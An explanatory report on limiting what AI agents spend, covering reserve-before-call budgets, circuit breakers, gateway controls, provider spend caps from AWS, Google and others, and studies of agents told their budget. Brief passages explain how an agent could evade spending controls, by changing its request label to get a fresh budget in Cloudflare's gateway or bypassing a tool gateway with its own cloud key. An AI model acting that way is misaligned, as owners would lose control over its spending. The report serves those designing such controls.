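Khan (2026) reproduced this error in *Token Budgets* with three workers that shared a budget of $0.0006 and called Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost $0.00023. Without a lock, which makes workers check and reserve one at a time, all three calls went through in each of 30 trials, costing $0.00069 per trial. With a lock, no trial went over budget, but only one call in each got through because each call had to reserve $0.00031 and the budget could not cover two reservations. The trials were nearly identical by design, so the result shows how the error happens but not how often it occurs in real software.

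Khan also tried dividing the budget equally among the three workers in advance. When the total was $0.0006, no worker's share covered the reservation for a call, but when it was $0.001, all three completed their calls within the budget. Dividing the budget avoids a lock, but one worker can run out of money while another has plenty left.

Checking the budget after each call isn't enough, even for a single worker, because the call that exceeds the budget has already run. Khan compared five existing tools on an agent that kept retrying a failed step. Some limited the number of steps, and others added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded a 2-cent cap in all 30 runs, while a program that reserved the money before each call never did. In a related test with a lower cap, step limits overshot by as much as 1,395% of the cap because they counted all calls equally, regardless of size.

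### When the true cost is unknown

If the connection drops during a call, the provider may already have done the work and charged for it. If the program then releases the reservation and lets the agent retry, it could pay twice but count only one payment. The program should keep the first reservation until it confirms the outcome, and reserve money for the retry separately.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software that carries out an agent's actions) that records each action and reserves the necessary budget before sending it. If a crash leaves no clear result, the runtime marks the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the action. It can ask the service for a receipt if the service supports this. Its budgets form a hierarchy, and money left in one doesn't give an agent permission to act. Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119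 cases, but those results concern permissions rather than money.

Keeping money reserved for calls with unknown outcomes can block useful work. If ten calls time out with $2 reserved for each, $20 of the budget is unavailable until someone finds out what the calls cost, which might have to wait for the next day's billing data.

Output is harder to price when a model produces hidden reasoning before its answer. The provider charges for the reasoning tokens too. Khan says they can amount to 5–50 times the visible output and that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover them. At $3 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs 0.3 cents, but 50,000 hidden tokens would add 15 cents. Some providers let the caller limit reasoning separately. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens would add about 1.5 cents to each reservation.

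Many models send their answers piece by piece, with the token count at the end, so a caller that cancels a response partway may never receive the count. The program should then treat the cost as unknown and keep the full reservation.

Khan's default method, which estimates tokens from the length of the text, was overly cautious, reserving 6.2 times the true cost on average. Asking the provider to count the tokens first reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

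Khan's trial with a 5-cent budget and 40 small tasks shows the effect. The program allowed 22 tasks, which cost a total of 4.04 cents, and refused the other 18. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but the program reserved an average of just over a cent per task.

Reservations also rely on accurate usage reports from the provider. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the true usage, and 666 of them went over budget. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Correcting the total against the real bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%. An owner whose bill arrives a day late can't correct the total that often, and could only use the bill to adjust the next day's budget.

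### What 63 budget overruns had in common

Khan, an independent researcher, also catalogued budget overruns in software for building agents. He selected 21 GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a cost or token limit or had a report about runaway spending. Searches for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop" produced 167 candidate reports, of which he kept 110. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns, 28 were cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or faulty control, 14 were requests for budget features and 5 were borderline cases.

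Khan sorted all 110 by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Missing or misleading cost figures | 22 |
| Growing context, the text that the model reads again with each call | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No working budget feature | 12 |
| Work handed to several agents at once | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are rough. A second person classified the reports independently and agreed with Khan only moderately about the causes, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more closely, at 0.84, about which reports were faults and which were feature requests. Khan designed the search to find failures, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. It also leaves out incidents that companies kept private.

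In the largest loss, one user reported unintentionally spending about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got into a loop while condensing its own history. Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. This is partly a result of the method, since people rarely report losses that were prevented.

Khan proposes a fix: a library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that uses the same value twice. A program can divide a budget among workers, but it won't compile if it copies the budget or spends it twice. The library would have directly prevented at most the 12 cases with no working budget feature. The other faults could still occur, although a cap would limit their cost.

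A four-line Python counter stayed within budget just as well for a single agent, and a counter with a lock did so for several agents. Rust's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock. But none of the 21 projects uses Rust, and Khan tested the library only on agents stuck in retry loops. The library also keeps its budget inside one running program, so a company that runs five copies, each with a $100 budget, could spend $500 unless the copies share a central budget service.

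### Circuit breakers

A $100 budget allows a retry loop to waste all $100. A circuit breaker can end the loop much earlier because it doesn't wait for the budget to run out. An owner can have it watch four things:

- **Total cost.** The breaker stops a task that should cost 50 cents once it has cost $5.
- **Rate of growth.** It stops an agent whose spending over the last five minutes is ten times its usual rate, or whose calls keep getting longer.
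- **Repetition.** It stops an agent after the same tool has failed five times. Counting identical requests would miss an agent that changes a detail each time.
- **Depth.** It limits how many generations of sub-agents an agent can create. If each agent starts three others, five generations produce 363 sub-agents, while two produce only 12.

Costs grow quickly when an agent resends a task's whole history with every call. Suppose the first call has 5,000 input tokens and each later one has 2,000 more than the last. At $1 per million tokens, the first ten calls cost 14 cents and the first hundred cost $10.40. The hundredth call alone costs 20 cents, 40 times as much as the first, even though the agent may be doing the same thing.

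A circuit breaker has three states. During normal operation, it is closed and lets calls through. When a limit is passed, it opens and blocks them. After a set time, it enters a trial state and allows one call. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens for another period. With one trial every ten minutes, a loop like the accounting agent's, at $3.33 a call, would cost $20 an hour instead of $50,000.

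Automatic trials suit a tool that may recover, such as a database that is briefly offline. They make less sense when the breaker opened because of total cost, since waiting doesn't make the task cheaper. In that case, a person should decide whether to close the breaker.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate limits for each cycle (one round of reasoning and action), each task and each day. A call has to fit within all three. With limits of 50 cents, $5 and $50, an agent stuck on one task would stop at $5. If it kept starting new tasks that cost $4 each, the daily limit would stop it during the thirteenth task.

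The guidance also recommends throttling, which slows calls down as the budget runs low. Suppose an agent with a $100 daily budget spends $10 an hour. If the program cuts this to $2.50 an hour after the first $80, the last $20 lasts eight hours instead of two, which gives the owner more time to respond. AWS recommends throttling for sustained heavy use. For a single runaway session, where throttling would only delay the waste, it recommends a complete stop.

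### When limits stop useful work

A fixed cap can end a legitimate task just before it finishes. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Persistent Billable State* while testing defences against denial-of-wallet attacks, which try to run up a victim's bill. An agent built on the model Mistral Small 4 completed 13 of 24 tasks with a fixed cap of 10 cents per session. It completed 22 with a policy that allowed further spending while the task was making progress, and this policy never cut off a task before completion.

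The defence limits the size of each prompt, the growth of the context, the number of further calls and the total spending. It contained all 41 recorded attacks under each of three settings. Recorded attacks can't adapt to the defence, though, so a live attacker might do better.

When the context grows too long, the program can shorten it instead of stopping the agent. Zhang and colleagues found that agents using two providers completed 10 and 11 of 12 tasks that needed earlier results when the history was compressed, but only 2 each when it was deleted. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21–36%.

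Of 3,830 public code repositories for connecting agents to tools, only 71 visibly included any of these four kinds of safeguard, and none included all four. Some owners may set limits elsewhere, such as in a gateway.

### How current systems enforce limits

A gateway is a service that every call passes through on its way to a model or tool. Several companies have built spending controls into theirs.

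**Amazon Bedrock AgentCore** is AWS's service for building and running agents. Its gateway can check an agent's tool requests against the owner's policies, a feature that became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway checked each request separately, so an agent could place any number of orders as long as each was below the per-order limit.

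In August, AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) announced temporal policies, whose decisions also depend on the agent's earlier actions in the session. A temporal policy can add up an agent's purchases and refuse the next one when the budget runs out. Before enforcing a policy, owners can run it in a mode that only logs its decisions. InfoQ (2026) warns that a policy that works when requests arrive one at a time can fail when an agent sends several at once, as in the example with 20 workers.

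The same announcement introduced limits on requests, tokens and open connections, which apply per second or per minute. The owner has to convert these limits to dollars, as with Bedrock's token quotas.

AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* says that changes take effect within 30 seconds and that, by default, the gateway lets requests through if the limiting service is unavailable. This keeps customers' applications running, but the limits can stop applying during a fault. An owner who uses them to control spending needs a second control that refuses any call it can't check.

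**Cloudflare AI Gateway.** In June 2026, Cloudflare (2026) added dollar budgets to its gateway as an open beta. Owners can set them for a day, week or month, and for a particular model, team or agent. According to *Spend limits*, the gateway checks the budget before each request but records the cost only after the request finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed the limit. When the budget runs out, the gateway refuses requests or sends them to a cheaper model.

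Budgets for individual agents depend on a label that the customer's software attaches to each request, and the gateway accepts whatever label it receives. If every label has its own budget, an agent that can change its label can get a new budget each time. An additional budget shared by all requests would close this gap. Cloudflare is also testing budgets tied to verified identities in a closed beta.

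Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices, built its own spending control for engineers who use Bedrock. AWS's *Tokenomics at scale* describes how Jamf's program reads Bedrock's logs every 15 minutes and multiplies each engineer's tokens by the list price. When an engineer reaches 80% of the daily budget, the program changes their permissions to block Claude Opus, the most expensive of the three models in AWS's example. At 100%, it also blocks the mid-priced Claude Sonnet. Claude Haiku stays available so that the engineer can keep working. An administrator can raise someone's limit for a fixed period.

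The 15-minute interval is adequate for most people but slow for a fast loop. At $583 an hour, the average rate in the stolen-key case described earlier, a loop could spend about $146 between checks. Spending on Haiku has no limit. The program's rule of charging any model missing from its price list at the highest rate is worth copying, because it prevents new models from being counted as free. Cloudflare's limits, by contrast, apply only to models with known prices.

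AWS re:Post's *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two similar designs. One uses billing data, costs about $3.50 a month and has an estimated delay of about an hour. That estimate is optimistic, because AWS says it updates billing data at most three times a day. The other design uses Bedrock's logs, costs about $15.50 a month and works in near real time.

| System | When it checks | What it counts | At the limit | Main weakness |
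|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore rate limits | Before each request | Requests, tokens and connections | Refuses requests | Allows requests if the limiting service fails |
| AgentCore temporal policies | Before each request | Earlier actions in the session, including purchases | Refuses the action | Simultaneous requests can defeat a badly written policy |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Before each request | Estimated dollars | Refuses requests or switches to a cheaper model | Simultaneous requests can exceed the budget |
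| Jamf | Every 15 minutes | Estimated dollars per engineer | Denies expensive models | Up to 15 minutes of spending between checks |

### Servers that a model gateway can't see

Waxell notes that cost controls for agents usually sit either in the cloud billing account or in a model gateway, and that only the billing account can detect a command to the cloud. A model gateway can price tokens, but it has no record of the servers an agent starts.

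In the half-hourly DN42 example, the servers cost $6,321. If the agent had made ten model calls for each of its 48 deployments, at 2.3 cents a call, it would have spent about $11 on tokens, and a gateway with a $20 budget would have allowed every call.

A tool gateway, such as AgentCore's, can check a server launch if the agent has to go through it. An agent that can run commands and holds an AWS key can bypass the gateway, so the owner has to give permission to launch servers to the gateway's tool, not the agent. Even then, a rule that adds up purchases has no amount to add, because a launch request doesn't include a price or an end time.

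### Leasing a server to the agent

The owner can supply both missing figures by leasing each server to the agent. The design below is derived from reserve-and-settle accounting, not taken from an existing product. Khan sketches a related idea, in which programs on different machines take out leases on a shared budget, but leaves it for future work and does not apply it to servers.

Suppose an agent wants a server that costs $3 an hour:

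1. The agent asks the budget program for the server for four hours.
2. The program reserves $12, or refuses if less than that remains.
3. The program starts the server and records when the lease ends.
4. Before the lease ends, the agent can ask to renew it, and the program reserves the money for the extra time.
5. If the agent doesn't renew, or the budget can't cover the renewal, a separate cleanup program deletes the server.
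6. The budget program replaces the reservation with the true cost. If the agent finished after an hour, $9 returns to the budget.

With a $100 budget and four-hour leases, the agent could run eight such servers at once. Reserving the full cost of each lease limits the spending rate to the budget divided by the length of the lease, here $25 an hour. Shorter leases allow faster spending. With one-hour leases, the same budget would allow 33 servers, at a total of $99 an hour.

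On DN42, a four-hour lease on one set of five servers would have reserved $43. A $100 budget would have covered two sets, and the program would have refused the third. The rent could not have exceeded $100 as long as the cleanup program worked.

If the cleanup program failed for ten hours, eight servers would cost $240 more than the agent had reserved. The program should therefore run separately from the agent, and someone should get an alert if it misses a run. The reservation should also include a few extra minutes for deletion.

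Deleting a server when its lease ends can destroy unfinished work. The agent needs a warning beforehand so that it can save its results, and the owner should exclude from automatic deletion any machine that holds the only copy of important data. The cleanup program also has to delete the server's disks.

The same rule works for long-term commitments if the program reserves their full price. A three-year commitment at 50 cents an hour costs $13,140, so a program with a $100 budget would reject it immediately.

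Network traffic is harder to budget for in advance because AWS doesn't know how much data a server will send. The program could reserve $9 for 100 gigabytes at $0.09 each, but it would have to monitor the traffic and cut the server off at 100 gigabytes. The program also can't count purchases that bypass it, so the owner still needs a limit on the whole account.

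## Monthly spending caps enforced by the provider

The provider handles every purchase in an account, including those that bypass a budget program, so it can better enforce a hard cap on the whole bill. Until 2026, AWS and Google customers who wanted a hard cap had to build one from budget alerts and scripts. Both companies released caps in the second half of that year, but AWS offered its cap to few customers and Google's covered few services.

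### How AWS spend limits work

AWS announced its spend limits on 16 September 2026 as part of a new sign-up process. A customer who signs up this way gets a project, which AWS defines as an AWS account plus settings for sharing it. On a paid plan, the customer can set monthly limits on up to ten projects and pays only for what each project uses. In an example from Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026), a project with a $50 limit that uses $32 of services costs $32 plus tax.

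The lowest limit an owner can set is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS bases the estimate on the month so far, the resources now running and the previous month's activity. The minimum is meant to keep normal variations in usage from triggering a pause, but a fault can raise it. If an agent has just started 50 servers, the owner has to stop them before setting a low limit. An expensive fault in May could also raise the minimum for June.

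AWS notifies the owner when actual costs reach 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, or when the project is on track to reach the limit within ten days. The owner can also turn on three early controls:

- About seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS blocks new resources with a service control policy. Existing ones keep running.
- About five days before, AWS pauses idle servers, databases and SageMaker endpoints, which run machine-learning models.
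- About four days before, AWS pauses the active resources that cost the most.

If the project still reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources.

AWS can refuse some purchases in advance. A domain name has a known price, so AWS rejects a purchase that would exceed the limit. A project can also buy only one domain every 24 hours, which prevents an agent stuck in a loop from buying 50 overnight.

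Project owners can raise or remove a limit at any time, and AWS applies the change immediately. The agent should therefore never have the owner's login.

### When a fault is too fast for the early controls

Suppose a project normally costs $10 a day and has a $500 monthly limit. After ten days it has spent $100 and is on course for $300 by the end of the month. An agent then starts wasting $272 an hour, the average rate in the DN42 incident, and uses up the remaining $400 in 88 minutes.

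Even with instant cost data, the three notices would go out 33, 61 and 77 minutes after the fault began. Once the forecast included the fault, the project would be less than two hours from its limit, so all three controls would be due at once instead of in stages. AWS's guide doesn't explain what happens in that case.

The early controls suit much slower faults. For the $400 to last seven days, the project can spend at most $57 a day, including $47 of waste, or just under $2 an hour. A single server of the type used on DN42 costs slightly more than that. If the agent wasted $20 a day, the project would reach its limit in about 13 days. AWS would block new resources after six days and pause the most expensive ones after nine, by which time the fault would have cost about $190.

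The control for idle resources is unlikely to catch a new agent's mistakes. An ordinary server counts as idle if, over the last 14 days, its processor use has peaked below 5% and its network traffic has stayed under 5 megabytes a day. A server that an agent created last week and no longer uses probably doesn't qualify yet, and a server that is busy scanning a network won't qualify at all.

AWS doesn't document how long it takes to pause a project after real spending reaches the limit. It says a new limit takes effect immediately, but this describes the setting rather than the age of the cost data. It also describes spend limits as a type of budget in AWS Budgets, where ordinary alerts can arrive 36 hours after the spending. Unless AWS uses more recent cost data for spend limits, the project in the example could cost about $10,300 before the pause, more than 20 times its limit.

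### Who pays for spending beyond the limit

A late pause matters much less to the customer if AWS pays for the excess. AWS calls the limit "the most you'll pay per month for a project". Read literally, that wording means the customer in the example would pay $500 before tax and AWS would cover the other $9,800.

AWS's rule for reactivating a paused project implies that it leaves some usage unbilled, although AWS doesn't explicitly promise to waive charges above the limit. The owner has to raise the limit to at least the month's spending so far plus "any usage that was not charged".

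The same rule could make the protection temporary. In the example, the new limit would have to be at least $10,300. AWS doesn't say whether it would then charge for the earlier usage. If it did, an owner who needed the project back that month would pay for all the usage the fault caused, so it is worth asking AWS before raising the limit.

A paused project may not restart when the next month begins. AWS's announcement, quoted by Willison, says the project is "paused for that month", which suggests that it restarts on the first. However, the user guide says the only way to reactivate a project is to raise the limit. It also says AWS deletes the project's data after 90 days without action, so a pause can evidently continue past the end of the month.

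If AWS does absorb the excess, someone could abuse this by setting a $20 limit, starting thousands of dollars' worth of servers and using them until the pause. Quotas restrict how much they could use. They also can't start the servers first and then set a $20 limit, because the minimum limit depends on what is already running.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that enforcement isn't instant and that customers pay for any excess. A fast cap is still good enough for many faults. If Google took ten minutes to stop a fault costing $272 an hour, the customer would pay about $45 extra. But at the accounting agent's rate of $833 a minute, the same delay would cost more than $8,000.

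### How Google's spend caps work

Google released its caps as a public preview in late July 2026. They became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month. Google sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, then blocks new requests to that service. Requests already in progress finish, and the customer pays for them.

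Google estimates costs from list prices instead of waiting for the bill. The estimate doesn't subtract discounts or credits, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap loses access after spending $800. But the cap can also stop an agent that is using up promotional credit. Google's ordinary budgets leave out usage covered by credits by default.

Nambi says caps on AI services act within minutes. According to Google's documentation, caps on services without a fast cost estimate depend on ordinary billing data, which can be a day old, but the documentation doesn't list those services. Cloud Run also supports caps, but they may not act as fast as caps on Gemini.

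Because of the delay, Google recommends leaving a margin, as it does for automatic shutdowns on ordinary budgets. *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (Aleinikov, 2026) suggests setting the cap at 80–90% of the most the customer can afford, which leaves a margin of $50 to $100 for someone who can afford $500. A fixed percentage is a poor guide, however, because the margin needed depends on how fast the agent spends. At $272 an hour, $50 to $100 covers a delay of 11 to 22 minutes, but the accounting agent would spend that much in four to seven seconds.

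The caps still don't cover virtual machines. Google's documentation from November lists the same four services as the July announcement:

- the Gemini API
- Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI
- Cloud Run
- Cloud Run functions

Aleinikov counts six by adding two services from Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. He warns that the caps don't stop charges for ordinary servers, databases or network traffic. An agent that started the DN42 servers on Google Cloud could keep them running whatever caps its owner had set. Google says it will extend the caps to more services.

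Even for a covered service, the cap blocks only new usage. Google keeps charging for storage and other resources that exist continuously, and for capacity the customer has committed to buy.

The narrow scope also makes the total limit easy to misjudge. A project with a $500 cap on Gemini and a $500 cap on Cloud Run can spend $1,000 on the two, plus any amount on uncapped services. A company with 40 projects that each use both services needs 80 caps. The November release makes that number manageable by letting software create them.

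### How a Google cap ends

During the preview, a blocked service stayed blocked until someone lifted the cap by hand, according to Google Cloud. Since November, Google has also lifted caps automatically at the start of each month. This restores service for customers who forget to do it themselves, but it also lets an agent that is still retrying start spending again, as with AWS's monthly budget actions.

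Lifting a cap by hand is riskier, because the cap won't take effect again that month unless the owner also raises the amount. Someone rushing to restore a service could lift the cap and leave the agent without one for the rest of the month. It is safer to find the cause first, then set a higher amount when lifting the cap.

Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps and unblocks any service they had stopped, so the agent shouldn't have permission to do that either.

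### Caps from other providers

**Vercel**, which hosts websites and web applications, can pause a project when it reaches its budget, but the owner has to turn this on. According to Vercel's *Spend Management*, the company checks spending every few minutes, and usage continues until the pause. Visitors to the main site then get an error. Charges continue for storage and for existing preview sites, which developers use to test changes before publishing them. Raising the budget doesn't restart paused projects, so the owner has to resume each one by hand.

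When a Vercel budget covers a whole team, one agent's overspending takes every project on the team offline. Pausing the projects doesn't stop the team's use of Vercel's AI gateway, which needs its own budget. An agent that spends most of its money on model calls could therefore keep spending after the projects go offline.

**Azure** has long had a spending limit, but only for subscriptions that come with credit, such as free accounts. The limit equals the credit, and the customer can remove it but can't change it. Pay-as-you-go subscriptions don't have one, so their owners depend on budgets and scripts.

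OpenAI and Anthropic both added spending limits in the summer of 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*). Anthropic released a tool on 2 July that lets companies manage Claude spending limits through software. On 22 July OpenAI restored hard limits for projects and organisations that use its models through the API, having removed them earlier in the year. Customers who rely on a provider's cap should therefore check periodically that it still exists.

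Baker, whose company sells tools for managing business software, distinguishes limits on one run of an agent, which he attributes to Anthropic, from limits on a month's bill, which he attributes to OpenAI. An owner needs both kinds, for the same reason that AWS recommends separate limits for each task and each day. Baker doesn't say how fast either company enforces its limits or who pays for any spending above them.

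Like cloud budgets, these caps don't count what an agent spends with other companies.

**Amazon Bedrock Gateway** gives each user, group or application a budget in dollars. Goldstuck quotes AWS's Matt Garman as saying the gateway enforces the budget before a request reaches the model. If it reserves the cost of each call beforehand, it could avoid the overshoot that affects Google's caps. Like those of other model gateways, its budgets don't cover servers.

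Prepayment is an older way to get a similar result. Heaton (2026) points out in *A billing alert is not a spending limit* that many AI providers let customers buy credit in advance and turn off automatic top-ups. With top-ups off, Albergotti's loop would have ended when his first credit ran out.

New customers on AWS's free plan get $100 in credit and can earn another $100, and AWS can't bill them for anything beyond that credit (Vogel, *You Deleted Everything and AWS Is Still Charging You*). The account closes when the credit runs out or six months pass, so the plan suits a student's experiment better than an agent whose work someone needs to keep.

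| | AWS spend limit | Google spend cap | Vercel project pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One project | One of four services in one project | Metered usage of one project or a whole team |
| Speed | No published figure | Minutes for AI services | Up to several minutes |
| Excess spending | AWS appears to absorb it, at least until the owner raises the limit | Customer pays | Customer pays |
| Ends when | Owner raises the limit | The next month begins or someone lifts it | Owner resumes each project |
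| Available in December 2026 | To a limited group of new customers | To direct customers, but not through resellers | On Pro plans and some Enterprise plans |

In October, Heaton reported that AWS was still releasing its spending limit to only some customers. On 4 December, *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, still said that AWS didn't offer one. That was wrong for customers with the new kind of account, but those with older accounts still had to build their own. The new accounts also lack some AWS services, so a company can't assume that its existing software would run in one.

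### What a stop can destroy

AWS uses the word "pause" for several different actions. The control that acts about four days before the limit deletes some resources:

| Resource | What AWS does | What the owner has to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Copies its network disks, deletes it and releases its fixed internet addresses | Start a new server from the copies and update anything that used the old address |
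| Database | Stops it, but keeps charging for storage | Start it again |
| Lambda function | Disconnects the events that trigger it | Reconnect them |
| Reserved capacity for a Bedrock model | Deletes the capacity and, for a custom model, the model's weights | Buy new capacity and retrain a custom model |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, so deleting them destroys the model. The training data remains in storage, but the owner has to pay to train the model again. If retraining costs $2,000, enforcing a $500 limit by deleting the weights costs the owner four times the limit.

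AWS describes the early controls as gentler than pausing the whole project at the limit. That is usually true of blocking new resources, but the control on expensive resources can do more damage than the pause, which AWS says preserves data. An owner with a custom model should leave that control off or keep the model in another project.

The most expensive resource also may not be the one causing the overrun. Suppose a custom model normally costs $400 a month and an agent's forgotten servers push the forecast above $500. AWS could delete the model because it costs the most, and leave the forgotten servers running.

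AWS stops databases without deleting them, but they restart automatically after seven days. AWS then stops them again if the project is still at risk of reaching its limit.

When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it, then permanently deletes its data after 90 days if nobody responds. This is useful for clearing out unneeded test projects, but it could also destroy a year's research data if the project's only owner has left the company and the notices go to an address that nobody reads. Project owners should keep a copy of important data outside the project.

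Google's caps don't delete resources or data, but a program that depends on a blocked service fails. After someone lifts the cap, the service can take an hour to work normally again.

### Should hard caps be the default?

Willison wants hard caps by default partly because coding agents make it easy to start things that cost money. A person can ask for an application and get one that calls paid services whose prices they have never checked. He has heard from people who refuse to use AWS for personal projects because they fear a ruinous bill. He also wants agents to recommend providers with hard caps and to warn beginners about services without them.

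The default matters because the people who most need a cap are often the least likely to look for one. Someone who gives an agent full access to an AWS account, as the DN42 operator did, may not think to change a billing setting.

The case against caps applies mainly to services that have to stay up. Heaton describes a cap as a choice between two failures, stopping the service or letting the bill grow. Help Net Security adds that the traffic that makes an application worth keeping online also uses up its budget, so a cap can take a site down because it has become popular. An attacker could also take a site down by sending requests until it reaches its cap.

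AWS accepts part of this objection. It says it designed spend limits for experiments, learning and test environments, and it recommends them for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable. However, the pause lasts until the owner acts, so it may not be brief.

The choice depends on whether an hour of downtime costs more than an hour of the fault. Suppose a shop earns $300 an hour in profit and its owner is asleep for eight hours. A pause would cost $2,400, while a fault at $272 an hour would cost $2,176, so the shop would do slightly better without the cap. At the accounting agent's rate, the fault would cost $400,000 over the same eight hours, so pausing would be much cheaper even for a shop that needs to stay open.

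A live service can therefore use a much higher cap than a test project. If the shop normally spends $3,000 a month on cloud services, a cap of $15,000 leaves room for a sale that triples its bill. A loop like the accounting agent's would still reach that cap within 18 minutes. A high cap also makes it harder for an attacker to shut down the service deliberately, because they would first have to generate thousands of dollars of usage.

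A cap can also stop only part of a service. A Google cap on Gemini could switch off a shop's AI assistant while customers continue to place orders, if the shop's software can work without the assistant. Vercel can notify the site owner's program when spending reaches a threshold, and the program can replace the site with a static version that costs less to run.

Default caps are hardest to introduce for existing accounts, because a sudden cap could shut down live services whose owners had missed the announcement. In June 2026 Cloudflare took a more cautious approach and began creating a $10 alert for eligible accounts that didn't have one (Cloudflare, *Budget alerts now on by default for Pay-as-you-go accounts*, 2026). The alert doesn't stop spending, and it arrives the day after spending passes the threshold.

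New projects don't have this problem because they have no customers yet. A provider could give each one a low cap from the start and ask the owner to raise or remove it before the project goes live. AWS comes close by offering a limit when a new customer moves to a paid plan, but the customer can decline it. Google and Vercel customers have to set up a cap themselves, so those who never open the billing settings have no cap.

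## Whether agents can keep to a budget on their own

Quotas, budget programs and provider caps all act on an agent from outside. An owner can also tell the agent its budget and rely on it to economise, give a warning or stop. This takes one sentence in the agent's instructions, so it would be the easiest control to use if it worked.

### Telling an agent its budget

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested that sentence on agents that repair faulty Python programs. The main experiment covered 136 programs, with four runs per program in each group. The budget was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two repair attempts. One group had the budget enforced and also read an unrelated sentence, to test whether any extra sentence would have the same effect as the budget sentence.

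| What the agent faced | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced but not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, with an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Agents that were told their token budget but not held to it used six times the budget on average. Most of those tokens came from 121 of the 544 runs, which continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Enforcement ended such runs early and cut the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179, but the share of programs repaired fell by 20 percentage points. Telling agents about an enforced budget worked no better than showing them an unrelated sentence, and neither did a running count of the tokens left.

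The tests used fairly small open models on short programs, so a stronger model might respond differently. How much work is lost also depends in large part on where the owner sets the limit. In a smaller set of programs, raising the enforced budget from one attempt to four increased the share repaired from 63% to 82%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result with web-search agents in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. Their Budget Tracker shows an agent how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain. With the tracker and limits of 10 searches and 10 page visits, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of a set of hard questions correctly, at 6.8 cents per question. Without the tracker, it needed limits of 100 to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents per question, so the tracker version cost 31% less for similar accuracy.

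However, most of that saving came from the lower limit. With a limit of 10 and no tracker, the agent spent only 5.2 cents per question and answered 10.3% correctly. Each correct answer cost about 50 cents, compared with 53 cents with the tracker and 79 cents under the higher limit. The tracker helped the agent find more answers within a limit that the software enforced anyway. It may have worked better than Nabi's token counts because an agent can count ten searches exactly but can't easily predict how many tokens its next step will use.

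Showing an agent prices doesn't guarantee sensible choices either. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget and a price list on which a local search cost 18 units and a deep-research tool cost 260. On 72 tasks that a cheap search could solve, Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 spent too little instead, never using the deep-research tool on 115 tasks that required it. Raising its budget from below the price of deep research to above it increased the share of tasks on which it used the expensive option only from 0% to 3%, which suggests that an agent can stay within its budget without taking the budget into account.

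### Predicting the remaining cost

To economise well or give a useful warning, an agent has to estimate what the rest of its task will cost. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this with five models on four kinds of task:

- **Sokoban**, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, with a budget of 2,500 tokens.
- **Search-R1**, questions that can take several searches to answer, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
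- **SWE-bench**, real software faults from GitHub, with up to 160 turns.
- **Warehouse**, a simulated business with real sales data, where the agent orders and ships stock within limits on money, time and storage space.

The researchers first ran each agent without enforcing a budget and recorded every step. They then showed the same model the record up to a given step, with the amount used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound or declare the task impossible within the budget. Because they asked afterwards, making the estimates did not add to the task's measured usage.

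For a run that succeeded, a range scored points only if it contained the true remaining cost:

score = 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / true remaining cost

The score can't fall below zero. If the agent uses 1,000 tokens, a predicted range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, and a range of 600 to 1,400 scores 0.2. A range of 400 to 800 scores zero because it doesn't include 1,000, and a prediction of "impossible" also scores zero. The researchers scored predictions of success and failure separately, so a model couldn't do well by calling every task feasible.

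Skill at a task turned out to be a poor guide to skill at predicting its cost. The correlation was about 0.35, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure is rough. In one place the paper gives it for success against accurate ranges, and in another for success against predictions of feasibility. The individual results show the same gap, as on SWE-bench:

| Model | Faults fixed | Ranges containing the true cost | Failed runs it flagged as impossible |
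|---|---|---|---|
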